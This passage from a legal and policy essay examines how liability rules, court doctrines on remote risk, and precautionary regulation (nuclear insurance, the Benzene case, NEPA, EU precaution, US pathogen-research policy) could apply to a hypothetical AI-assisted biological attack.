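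The size of the award would also depend on the disputed probability. If the company in the sample case could insure $1 billion of the $13.7 billion loss, a jury would have to value the yearly risk of losing the other $12.7 billion, which is $12,700 on Expert A's estimate and $635 million on Expert E's. A company facing such an award would have a reason to hide or quietly settle near misses, which regulators most need to hear about.

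The proposal's biggest weakness is its reliance on near misses. A model might cause many small accidents that provide no evidence about biological attacks, and the first successful attack might be the catastrophe. The proposal works best for dangers that show up first in smaller failures, such as the danger of AI systems ignoring instructions.

### Capped and insured liability for nuclear accidents

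Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover the worst reactor accidents and companies were unwilling to build reactors without protection.

The operator of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, paid in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the total comes to roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, although Congress has promised to consider further compensation. After a serious accident, operators must give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not need to prove negligence.

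Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators do not pay for the risk above it. The cap also recreates Shavell's problem, since an operator gains nothing financially by preventing losses beyond it. But the shared payments give each company a stake in its competitors' safety, and after Three Mile Island the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses every reactor, so safety does not depend on liability.

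A $16 billion fund would just cover the $13.7 billion loss in the sample case, but an attack that killed 100,000 people would cost $1.37 trillion at the same value per life, about 85 times the fund. There are far fewer frontier developers than reactors, so each would have to contribute much more to a fund of the same size. The shared payments would at least make developers care about their competitors' safeguards.

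### Liability proposals in 2026

The Price-Anderson Act caps nuclear operators' liability, and in return they must carry insurance, be licensed and accept rules that make claims against them easier. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), bill SB 3444, would give AI developers more protection and require much less of them.

The bill covers *critical harm*, meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI system acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would be liable for such harm only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on its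 tests. It could skip these steps for a model that it did not reasonably expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

This is the reverse of an F-N curve, under which the rules become stricter as the death toll rises. A developer whose carelessness contributed to an attack with 99 casualties could face an ordinary negligence claim, but the shield would apply if there were 100. The protocol must describe the developer's risk thresholds, but the bill does not specify how strict they should be.

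In the sample case, the victims would have to show that the company was reckless, which usually means it consciously ignored a substantial and unjustified risk. Expert E's estimate might support that claim if the company had seen it, but Expert B's probably would not, even if a cheap safeguard would have prevented the attack. The shield would therefore remove liability for the kind of carelessness in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*.

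The bill returned to the Illinois Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's page for *SB3444* (2026). In July Governor Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, which requires independent safety audits of frontier models from January 2027, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Other proposals would make lawsuits easier. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for state legislatures, treats frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity subject to strict liability for catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), the advocacy group that published the bill, says in its summary that victims would not have to prove a defect and could recover the full amount from any frontier developer in the chain. A developer that releases a model's weights would remain liable for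 five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from modified versions. Foreseeability would therefore still limit liability for open models, even though liability would not require negligence.

U.S. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Because agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, the draft may matter less for the sample case, where a person commits the attack with a model's help.

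The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would create a federal right to sue based on product liability. It would allow claims including defective design, failure to warn and broken warranties, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A plaintiff can support a design claim by showing that a reasonable alternative design was available, which again involves comparing risks and costs. Senator Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

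Liability may receive more attention in 2027. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on company liability and independent testing, as EconoTimes reported in *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Combining the two would suit this kind of risk, because required tests would produce the evidence that liability alone discourages companies from collecting. Courts could then use that evidence to decide whether a company had taken reasonable care.

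## When courts treat a risk as too remote to count

A court or agency can also refuse to consider a risk. The *minimum showing* is what someone must establish about a risk before a court or agency will consider it, however large the possible harm. A risk that meets this requirement is relevant, but not necessarily unacceptable. A minimum showing can concern probability, requiring that the event be likely enough to matter, or evidence, requiring a good reason to think the event could happen. A warning about AI can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other.

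### The Benzene case

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had no direct evidence of deaths at 10 parts per million. It relied on a general policy for substances that cause cancer. Under that policy, OSHA presumed that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and it set the lowest feasible limit.

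The U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on workplace benzene exposure in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Justice Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that a "safe" workplace need not be free of risk. Before tightening a limit, OSHA had to find that workers faced a "significant risk" and that the change would reduce it.

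Stevens said, for example, that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not a significant risk. But a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant, he said, if regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal.

The first risk is for a single drink and the second is for regular exposure, so the factor of a million between them overstates the difference. Someone who has eight drinks a day for 70 years takes about 200,000 drinks, which brings the total risk to about 1 in 5,000, or a fifth of the risk Stevens thought might be significant.

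In his U.S. Supreme Court opinion, Stevens put the burden on OSHA to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not". If a 1 in 1,000 risk of death is significant, OSHA had to show that the odds were probably at least that high, not that any given worker would probably die. It did not need an exact figure, because the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket", and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Stevens also accepted that deciding which level of risk is significant is largely a matter of policy.

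Only three of the nine justices joined the part of the opinion containing the two examples and the burden of proof. A fourth agreed that OSHA had to find a significant risk. Justice Marshall, dissenting with three others, objected that an agency with poor data would have to wait for deaths or "deceive the public" with a meaningless finding. Stevens replied that OSHA had not tried to estimate the risk. OSHA had even rejected industry testimony that current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. At that rate, 15 workers would die over a 45-year working life, or 1 in 2,000.

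OSHA adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, after estimating that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause 95 leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. Marshall's concern about delay had merit, since workers waited seven years for a limit that the evidence turned out to support. But the estimate gave OSHA a much stronger case for the rule.

Regulators have since treated one in a thousand over a working life as a benchmark for significant risk. When OSHA (2006) set a limit for hexavalent chromium, a metal compound that causes lung cancer, it calculated the extra risk from 20 and 45 years of exposure. Even the new limit left a lifetime risk of 10 to 45 in 1,000, because OSHA judged that stricter limits were not feasible across industry. The benchmark therefore triggers regulation but does not cap the risk that a rule may leave in place. In its 2025 notice *Benzene*, OSHA still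 cites the 1980 ruling as the source of its duty to find a significant risk. OSHA also uses the test to justify removing rules. According to Haynes Boone's *OSHA Issues Wave of Rules*, the agency proposed dropping a workplace lighting standard because the standard "does not reduce a significant risk to workers".

Whether the sample case passes depends on whose risk the agency counts.

| Expert | One person's risk of death over 45 years | Chance of at least one attack over 45 years |
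|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 180 billion | 0.0045% |
| B | 1 in 1.8 billion | 0.45% |
| C | 1 in 180 million | 4.4% |
| D | 1 in 36 million | 20% |
| E | 1 in 3.6 million | 90% |

OSHA measures the risk to an individual worker. Measured that way, with the risk spread over the world's population, all five estimates are far below one in a thousand. If the agency instead counts the chance of an attack, only Expert A's estimate is below that threshold. The agency would need reputable scientific support for whichever estimate it used, but it would not have to prove that Expert E was right.

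### "Remote and speculative" harm

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the significant environmental effects of major decisions, such as licensing a reactor, but does not require a particular decision. Agencies may leave out effects that are "remote and speculative", and opponents of nuclear plants have often gone to court over what that phrase covers.

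In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), residents challenged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval of a storage facility for spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The Commission had refused to consider a terrorist attack on the facility, partly because nobody could calculate the probability of one. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this reason was inadequate because an agency can study likely methods of attack, weak points and possible releases of radiation without putting a number on the threat. The court also found it hard to see how the Commission could call an attack speculative while carrying out a "top to bottom" review of security against such attacks.

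The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, disagreed in 2009, when New Jersey wanted the Commission to consider an air attack before relicensing the Oyster Creek plant. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) explains that the court considered the link between relicensing and an attack too remote for relicensing to count as the cause. The same dispute would arise over AI misuse, since an attacker's decision comes between the model's release and the harm. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning seems better suited to AI, because a government that tests whether models can help with biological weapons already treats such an attack as a real possibility.

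The clearest statement of how agencies must weigh probability and consequence also comes from a case about used nuclear fuel, *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The Commission had found that plants could safely store fuel in pools of water for 60 years after their licences expired. It considered a pool fire so unlikely that it did not examine the consequences. Chief Judge Sentelle (2012), of the appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit), held that an agency may ignore the consequences only if the probability is effectively zero. Otherwise it must consider both, putting "the weights on both sides of the scale".

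Low probability alone is therefore rarely enough to make a risk too remote to count. But Sentelle rejected the opponents' argument that any probability above zero requires a full environmental impact statement. An agency doesn't need one if it weighs the harm by its likelihood and finds the expected harm insignificant. The Commission had also promised that a permanent store for the waste would exist "when necessary". The court rejected that promise because the Commission had not considered what would happen if nobody built one.

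NEPA applies to federal decisions, so it would cover the release in the sample case only if a federal agency had to approve it. None of the five experts puts the probability of the attack at zero, and courts have set no figure below which a probability counts as zero. The agency would therefore have to study what the attack could do, even if it believed Expert A. It could then reasonably call Expert A's expected harm of 0.001 deaths a year insignificant, but it would be much harder to say that of Expert E's 50 deaths a year.

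### The Supreme Court's *Seven County* decision

In 2025 the Supreme Court made such findings much harder to challenge. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A federal board had written more than 3,600 pages on the railway's effects, but it had not fully analysed the extra drilling and refining that the line might encourage. Justice Kavanaugh (2025) held in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that the board did not have to analyse those effects fully. Courts must give agencies "substantial deference" on how much to study and on whether a predicted effect is significant.

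Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the decision clarified, modified or replaced the old standard. The National Association of Environmental Professionals counted 13 appeals court rulings since the decision and put the agencies' success rate at 92%. The sample is small, and agencies usually won before 2025 as well.

After the decision, agencies must still weigh both probability and consequence. The D.C. Circuit applied the decision and this rule together in July 2026, after environmental groups challenged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's finding that severe reactor accidents have a "small" environmental impact given their low probability. The groups argued that ageing parts and climate change would make accidents more likely. Judge Garcia (2026), in *Beyond Nuclear v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, upheld the finding, partly because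 the Commission's estimate would have to be more than 100 times too low to put its conclusion in doubt, a margin the groups had not disputed.

An agency can defend a decision based on an uncertain probability if it leaves a wide margin for error. That would be harder in the sample case. Suppose an agency relied on Expert A's estimate of 1 in a million and left a hundredfold margin, so that it would still consider a 1 in 10,000 risk small. The estimates of Experts C, D and E would all exceed that limit.

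*Seven County* could also support the Third Circuit's view of terrorism. Kavanaugh wrote that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, particularly those it has no power to regulate. An agency might argue that a customer's attack is separate from the release of a model. This argument would be weak if the agency could order the company to add safeguards, because the agency would then have some power to prevent the attack. The Commission is now rewriting its environmental rules and cites *Seven County* as one reason. The California Attorney General has asked it to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the proposal lacks sufficient analysis.

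### Standing to sue over a small chance of harm

A person must have *standing* for a federal court to review such a decision, and standing requires an actual or imminent injury. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged a rule that allowed new production of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The group's expert expected the extra ultraviolet light to cause more than 10 deaths and 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers in the United States over many decades.

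The D.C. Circuit first dismissed the case because each person's yearly risk of dying because of the rule was only 1 in 4.2 billion. On rehearing, it reversed itself on standing after considering the lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer, about 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so the rule could be expected to cause skin cancer in two to four of them. That was enough for standing, although the group lost the case on other grounds.

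Courts have since become stricter. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), the D.C. Circuit required plaintiffs to show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm after the increase. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an organisation does not have standing merely because some unidentified member will probably suffer harm.

People who live near a hazard can establish standing more easily. In the 2026 reactor case, Garcia accepted that members living near nuclear plants had standing because they were exposed to the risk of a severe accident, and did not ask how large that risk was. A group challenging a decision about an AI model cannot point to members who live near the hazard. Even on Expert E's estimate, a group with half a million members would expect only 0.14 deaths among them over 45 years. A legislature that wants courts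 to review decisions about AI catastrophes should not rely on private groups to bring the cases, though states or companies may find it easier to show an injury.

### Suits to stop the Large Hadron Collider

The closest precedent for an alleged extinction risk concerns the Large Hadron Collider, a machine built near Geneva by the European research organisation CERN to smash protons together at very high energies. Before it started in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a microscopic black hole that would grow until it consumed the Earth.

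Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii over the Large Hadron Collider. *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* (Cuniberti, 2008) describes them as a Spanish science writer and a retired American radiation safety officer. In *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, they argued that the US government had contributed to the collider without the environmental review that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires. The judge dismissed the case because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost and did not control the collider, so its contribution was not a "major federal action".

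An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because Wagner lacked standing. It held that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury, and that the lack of an environmental report would not cause the Earth's destruction. Tan recounts in a Michigan law journal that the German chemist Otto Rössler led a similar attempt at the European Court of Human Rights, which also declined to halt the project. MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* (2010) attributes the failure of these actions to jurisdictional problems rather than the scientific issues, because CERN has legal immunity in its member states.

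The physicists had a strong scientific argument that the collider was safe. Cosmic rays, some with more energy than the collider can produce, have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. Critics replied that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the planet, while one made in the collider might move slowly enough to stay. Physicists then pointed to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast-moving black holes and have survived. No comparable natural record exists for advanced AI, so a court could not dismiss a warning about it on the same ground.

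Even a court with jurisdiction would have had trouble applying the usual test for an injunction. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible, before a court grants a preliminary injunction. Read literally, that standard rules out an injunction even at Expert E's estimate of 5% a year. A judge who instead multiplied probability by loss could face an infinite loss of the kind Weitzman described, which would justify stopping the experiment at any probability above zero.

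### Residual risk in German law

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has given a fuller answer, because the German constitution obliges the state to protect life. In 1978 it considered the law under which authorities had approved a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar. Opponents argued that the legislature had left too many decisions about such a dangerous technology to officials. The court upheld the law, reasoning that demanding absolute safety would ignore the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost any use of technology.

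The court instead relied on "practical reason". The state may license a plant only if serious damage appears practically excluded according to the latest science and technology. Some uncertainty always remains beyond that point, and citizens must bear this *residual risk* as part of living in society.

The first condition in *Kalkar* is strict, although the decision is often cited as permission to accept small risks. If a licensing authority in the sample case took Expert C's estimate seriously, it could hardly call the attack practically excluded. Expert A's estimate of 1 in a million might meet the condition, but the court set no number and left much of that judgement to the legislature and the licensing authorities.

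A complaint about the collider came before the same court in 2010. A German woman living in Switzerland wanted the government to use its position in CERN to stop the experiments until someone had refuted the danger. The court refused to take up the complaint because she had not explained coherently how the damage could occur. General distrust of established physics was not enough, and she had to engage with the scientific arguments against her. The court added that the size of the feared harm did not excuse her from explaining how the experiments might cause it, because otherwise anyone could block any research by inventing a catastrophe.

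Like the EU rule against acting on a purely hypothetical risk, this test concerns evidence rather than probability. It works better for claims of extinction than a numerical floor would. Anyone can assign a one in a billion chance to an imagined disaster, and no court could show that the figure is too high, but a court can reject a claim with no proposed mechanism. However, a court may also reject a true warning that comes before the science needed to support it.

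The sample case would pass easily. Terrorists have already attempted biological attacks, and the model does well on biology tests, so the experts can describe how the model might help with one. A claim that an AI system could escape human control and kill everyone would face a harder test, because its supporters would have to describe the steps and answer the main objections. Researchers have published detailed arguments of this kind, so a court could not treat the claim as mere distrust of science, even if it found the claim unconvincing.

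### Judging the experts

Eric Johnson, an American law professor, thinks courts should hear such cases even when judges cannot follow the physics. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he proposed that a judge examine how the experts reached their conclusion. The judge would ask whether the underlying theory is unsettled, whether the safety work contains mistakes, whether the scientists accepted reassuring answers too readily, and whether they stand to gain from the project.

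Johnson drew on CERN's case for several of these questions. Physicists first argued that the collider could not make black holes. When new theories suggested that it might, they argued that any black hole would evaporate at once, and they later added the evidence from dense stars. Most of the panel that wrote CERN's 2008 safety report worked at CERN. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson 2017) extends the approach to other large experiments and argues that courts "can and must" evaluate such risks through qualitative reasoning.

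Scientists should respond to criticism, so a changing argument does not prove that the conclusion is wrong. The approach also needs experts with no stake in the answer, and Arvidsson (2023) lists the lack of them among the core obstacles to such cases. A judge who finds a safety report biased has reason to trust it less, but still doesn't know the probability of disaster.

The approach is useful in the sample case because it turns a dispute about numbers into questions that a judge can investigate, such as whether the company chose the experts, whether Expert A owns shares in the company, whether Expert E raises money by warning about AI, and why nobody ran the laboratory trial with novices. A company that skipped an affordable test and then relied on the lowest estimate would look bad under this review. The judge could order the laboratory trial without deciding which expert was right. Whether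 the court could admit the experts' numbers as evidence is a separate issue.

### "Significant" AI risk after *Loper Bright*

If Congress told an agency to block AI models that pose a "significant risk" of catastrophe, judges would decide for themselves what that phrase means. Under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts used to accept any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous word in a statute the agency administered. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

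As with "not insignificant" in New South Wales, courts would have to decide whether the word covers severity as well as probability. They would also have to decide whether the agency must consider the risk to each person or to society, and whether it should count the total risk or only the risk the model adds. An agency could spend years building a licensing system around one reading and lose it when a court chose a different one.

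Agencies keep more freedom over facts and policy because *Loper Bright* left deferential review of both in place, according to an article from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group. Courts would therefore defer more to an agency's reasons for believing Expert C over Expert A than to its definition of "significant". They might also defer to its choice of an exact cut-off, which the Benzene opinion treats as largely a policy matter. *Seven County* also requires courts to defer on which effects are significant, but it concerned NEPA, which only requires a report, and judges may more closely scrutinize an order that keeps a valuable product off the market. Under a separate line of cases, they also expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic importance.

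Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty when it drafts the statute. Under *Loper Bright*, it can give an agency the power to define a term, within limits that courts enforce. Congress could also write the main choices into the law. For example, the statute could measure risk as the added yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people, and let the agency set the probability that counts as significant.

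## Precautionary triggers: acting before the evidence is complete

A *precautionary trigger* is a rule that permits or requires action against a serious harm once there is some scientific ground for fearing it, before anyone knows how probable it is. It lets a government act earlier than it could under the Benzene case, which required the agency to find a significant risk first. Such rules draw on the broader *precautionary principle*, often summed up as "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes part of the principle's appeal to cases like asbestos, where regulators often disregarded possible harms because nobody had proved the cause, and proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

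### Harm, evidence and measure

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that the many versions of the principle share one structure. Each specifies a harm, the evidence needed to show that an activity might cause it, and the measure that follows. Changing any of the three changes the rule. For example, "If there is a plausible way for an AI model to help kill 1,000 people, test it before release" is a modest demand, but replacing "test it before release" with "ban it" would make it drastic.

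Weak versions of the precautionary principle only rule out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. The best known is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. It doesn't oblige a government to do anything in particular.

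Strong versions of the precautionary principle require whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe. Under the UN's World Charter for Nature of 1982, activities should not go ahead where people do not fully understand their possible harm to nature. Something close to this is already ordinary law for medicines, pesticides and food additives. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes prior approval of such products as one way of applying the principle, because the law treats them as hazardous until the manufacturer has done the scientific work to show otherwise.

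Prior approval works for medicines because companies can run trials that regulators accept as good evidence of safety. No comparable test can show that an AI model will never contribute to a catastrophe. A strong prior-approval rule would therefore come close to banning capable models until somebody devised such a test.

### What EU law requires before a government acts

The EU's treaties base environmental policy on the precautionary principle without defining it. The Commission's guidelines from 2000 also apply it to human, animal and plant health, and set two preconditions for using it. Officials must have identified a possible harmful effect, and the most complete scientific evaluation possible must have left the risk too uncertain to determine. The response is then a political decision. Governments can pass a binding law, fund research, warn the public or do nothing.

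The European Commission's guidelines do not require a probability. Under them, the lack of a quantitative estimate should not justify inaction, and officials should take account of a minority scientific view if its supporters are credible and reputable.

The EU's Court of First Instance largely endorsed this approach in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers had for years added low doses of antibiotics to animal feed to speed growth. In 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned four of them, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. It feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to humans, so that related medicines would stop working. Nobody had proved that this happened. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition saw no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the concern.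 The committee said a full assessment needed figures on how much resistance came from livestock.

The court upheld the ban and drew two limits, which Segnana (2002) sets out in *The Precautionary Principle*. A government can't act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture", but it doesn't need conclusive evidence that the risk is real or how serious the effects would be. There must be "some probability" of the harm, according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), but the court named no figure.

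The Council could also depart from its scientific committee's opinion, because scientists have no political responsibility for deciding which risks society should bear. But it had to give reasons of at least the same scientific quality. The court gave weight to the fact that antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible. It rejected the argument that the Council should have waited for more research, because waiting for the harm to appear would have defeated the purpose of precaution.

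In the companion case, *Alpharma v Council*, the Council had banned bacitracin zinc without asking the committee about that product. The court accepted this too, because the Council already had enough evidence about other antibiotics that posed the same problem.

These rulings leave governments wide discretion. Judges looked only for manifest errors and did not choose between the scientific views. The ban on conjecture therefore mainly requires governments to consult good, independent scientists and explain their decisions, and it gives companies little protection against a cautious government.

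### Proportionality, consistency and review

A government that passes the evidence test must still choose a suitable measure. The European Commission lists several duties, which apply to risk management generally.

*Proportionality* means that the measure should fit the level of protection the government has chosen, and should not aim at zero risk. The government should prefer tighter controls or less exposure to a ban if they would protect people equally well, but sometimes only a ban is adequate. Officials must also compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting with those of not acting, although protecting health takes precedence over economic considerations.

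*Consistency* means that measures should resemble those already taken in comparable areas where the science is complete. For example, a government that tolerates a well-understood 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a chemical accident killing 1,000 people would have to explain why it banned an AI model over a similar risk.

*Review* means that a precautionary measure is provisional. It lasts while the evidence remains inadequate and the risk seems too high to impose on society, so its end depends on scientific progress rather than a fixed date. Someone must therefore do the research, and the government may assign it to the producer. Under world trade rules on food safety, a country that restricts imports on incomplete evidence must likewise seek the missing information and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

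A provisional measure can still become permanent. The 1998 regulation described the ban on feed antibiotics as interim, but the EU extended it to all antibiotic growth promoters in 2006. Evidence of resistance had accumulated by then, so this is not an example of the duty failing, but it shows why a company would want to know in advance what evidence would end a restriction.

### When international law requires precaution

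*Pfizer* concerned what governments may do, but international law sometimes requires them to act. The *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished in 2001, cover activities with either a high probability of causing significant harm across borders or "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The greater the harm, the less likely it needs to be for the articles to apply, as on an F-N curve, but the articles give no numerical thresholds.

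The articles are not a treaty; the UN General Assembly "took note" of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). Their definition has nonetheless spread. The Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, used nearly the same words in a resolution on harm to areas outside any country's jurisdiction, such as the high seas.

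Applying the articles to AI would be difficult because they cover only harm through an activity's "physical consequences". According to the accompanying commentary, they cover the risk that a weapons stockpile explodes by accident, but not the risk that somebody uses the weapons in a war, because that use is not a consequence of storing them. A government could make the same argument about an attacker's use of an AI model.

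In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice went further and held that precaution is part of states' duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the environment. The duty requires *due diligence*, which means that states must make every reasonable effort but need not succeed. A state does not meet this duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", and it must actively seek the scientific information needed to judge how likely and how serious the harm is. The more probable and serious the harm, the more the state must do.

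The court called the required standard for climate change "stringent", but it was relying on a risk it considered "indisputably established". The evidence on AI catastrophes is much weaker. The opinion is also not binding and concerns the environment, so it creates no clear duty to prevent AI-assisted attacks. The duty to investigate would transfer most easily to AI, because a state can investigate a risk without knowing its probability.

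### US rules on risky pathogen research

Some biologists modify viruses and bacteria to learn how they might become more dangerous. A modified organism could escape from a laboratory, or someone could misuse the published method. US rules for this research use a trigger based on what the experiment is likely to produce, so a reviewer does not have to estimate the probability of a pandemic.

In May 2024 the United States Government (2024) adopted a policy requiring extra oversight of federally funded work that researchers could "reasonably" anticipate would create, transfer or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but that month President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a new policy within months. Reason (2025), an American magazine, reported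 in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that there were signs the National Institutes of Health was still funding risky work.

The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on 20 July 2026. The document lists seven outcomes, such as making an organism spread more easily or resist a treatment, and sets two levels of evidence.

| Policy | Evidence about the experiment | Consequence |
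|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The dangerous pathogen is a reasonably anticipated result | Extra oversight |
| 2026, lower level | It "could potentially" produce a listed outcome | Independent review before funding |
| 2026, upper level | It seeks or achieves a listed outcome, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so | No federal funding |

At both levels of the 2026 policy, the work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The lower level is a trigger and the upper one is an acceptance limit. Researchers first classify their own proposals and attest to the result in writing. The independent reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the proposals declared harmless each year. If work in progress appears to meet the upper level's definition, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A similar rule would suit AI developers, who often discover a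 model's abilities only after training it.

The policy's wording is less impressive. Neither of the two definitions specifies how large a risk must be to count as "substantial", and a great many experiments "could potentially" alter which animals a virus infects. The summary by ASPR, the federal preparedness agency, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), calls the policy "a single, clear standard", but SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the vague wording will complicate matters. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue guidance, and the suspension stays in force until they have issued it and the new reviews are in place.

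Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. The 2024 policy had already moved partly in that direction, since its pandemic category covered any pathogen that researchers might be expected to make dangerous enough to qualify. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. Designing a dangerous virus with an AI model is therefore generally not prohibited, but the policy applies once a federally funded proposal includes plans to make the virus.

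### Sunstein's objection

Infectious disease experts told *Infection Control Today* that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks ("Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?", 2026). If they are right, the precaution creates the same kind of risk it is meant to prevent.

The American law professor Cass Sunstein made this into a general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Regulation also creates dangers, so a strong precautionary principle forbids both regulating and not regulating. Suppose that releasing the model in the sample case would cause one expected death a year, as Expert C's estimate implies, and that the model also has a 1% chance of leading to a drug that saves 200 lives a year. Blocking the release would then cause two expected deaths a year. Nobody can prove that either choice is safe. Sunstein argued that the principle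 seems to give clear guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. For example, people can picture a new technology's victims more easily than the patients who never got a drug.

This is a sound objection to any rule that requires every option to be proven safe. It has less force against weak versions of the precautionary principle, which Sunstein accepted as sensible, and EU law already requires officials to examine the costs of acting. The philosopher Daniel Steel offered a more general reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argued that a version of the principle can justify a measure only if that version would not also forbid it. In the sample case, a permanent ban might fail Steel's test if there were good evidence that the model would speed up drug research. A three-month delay for a laboratory trial would probably pass, because it gives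 up few of the benefits.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein also proposed narrower principles for extreme cases. When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about it, they should be willing to pay to keep their options open, as an investor pays for the right to decide later. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case, partly because people neglect improbable but very large losses and politicians put off costs whose benefits come much later.

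If regulators cannot assign probabilities at all, Sunstein thought it could make sense to use *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They should still consider what they would give up to remove the worst case. It is debatable whether AI risk is that uncertain. The five experts give probabilities, but their estimates differ by a factor of 50,000, and a regulator might reasonably treat the probability as unknown.

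### Tiny chances of unlimited loss

Maximin ignores probability, so a careless version of it would rule out any activity that could conceivably lead to extinction. Calculating expected losses gives the same result if the loss has no upper limit, as in Weitzman's climate example.

Manson compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. The wager fails because other gods might punish that belief. Likewise, one can always imagine a precaution leading to catastrophe. Restricting an AI model that might help terrorists start a pandemic, for example, might also prevent scientists from using it to stop one. If both choices risk an infinite loss, the calculation cannot favour either.

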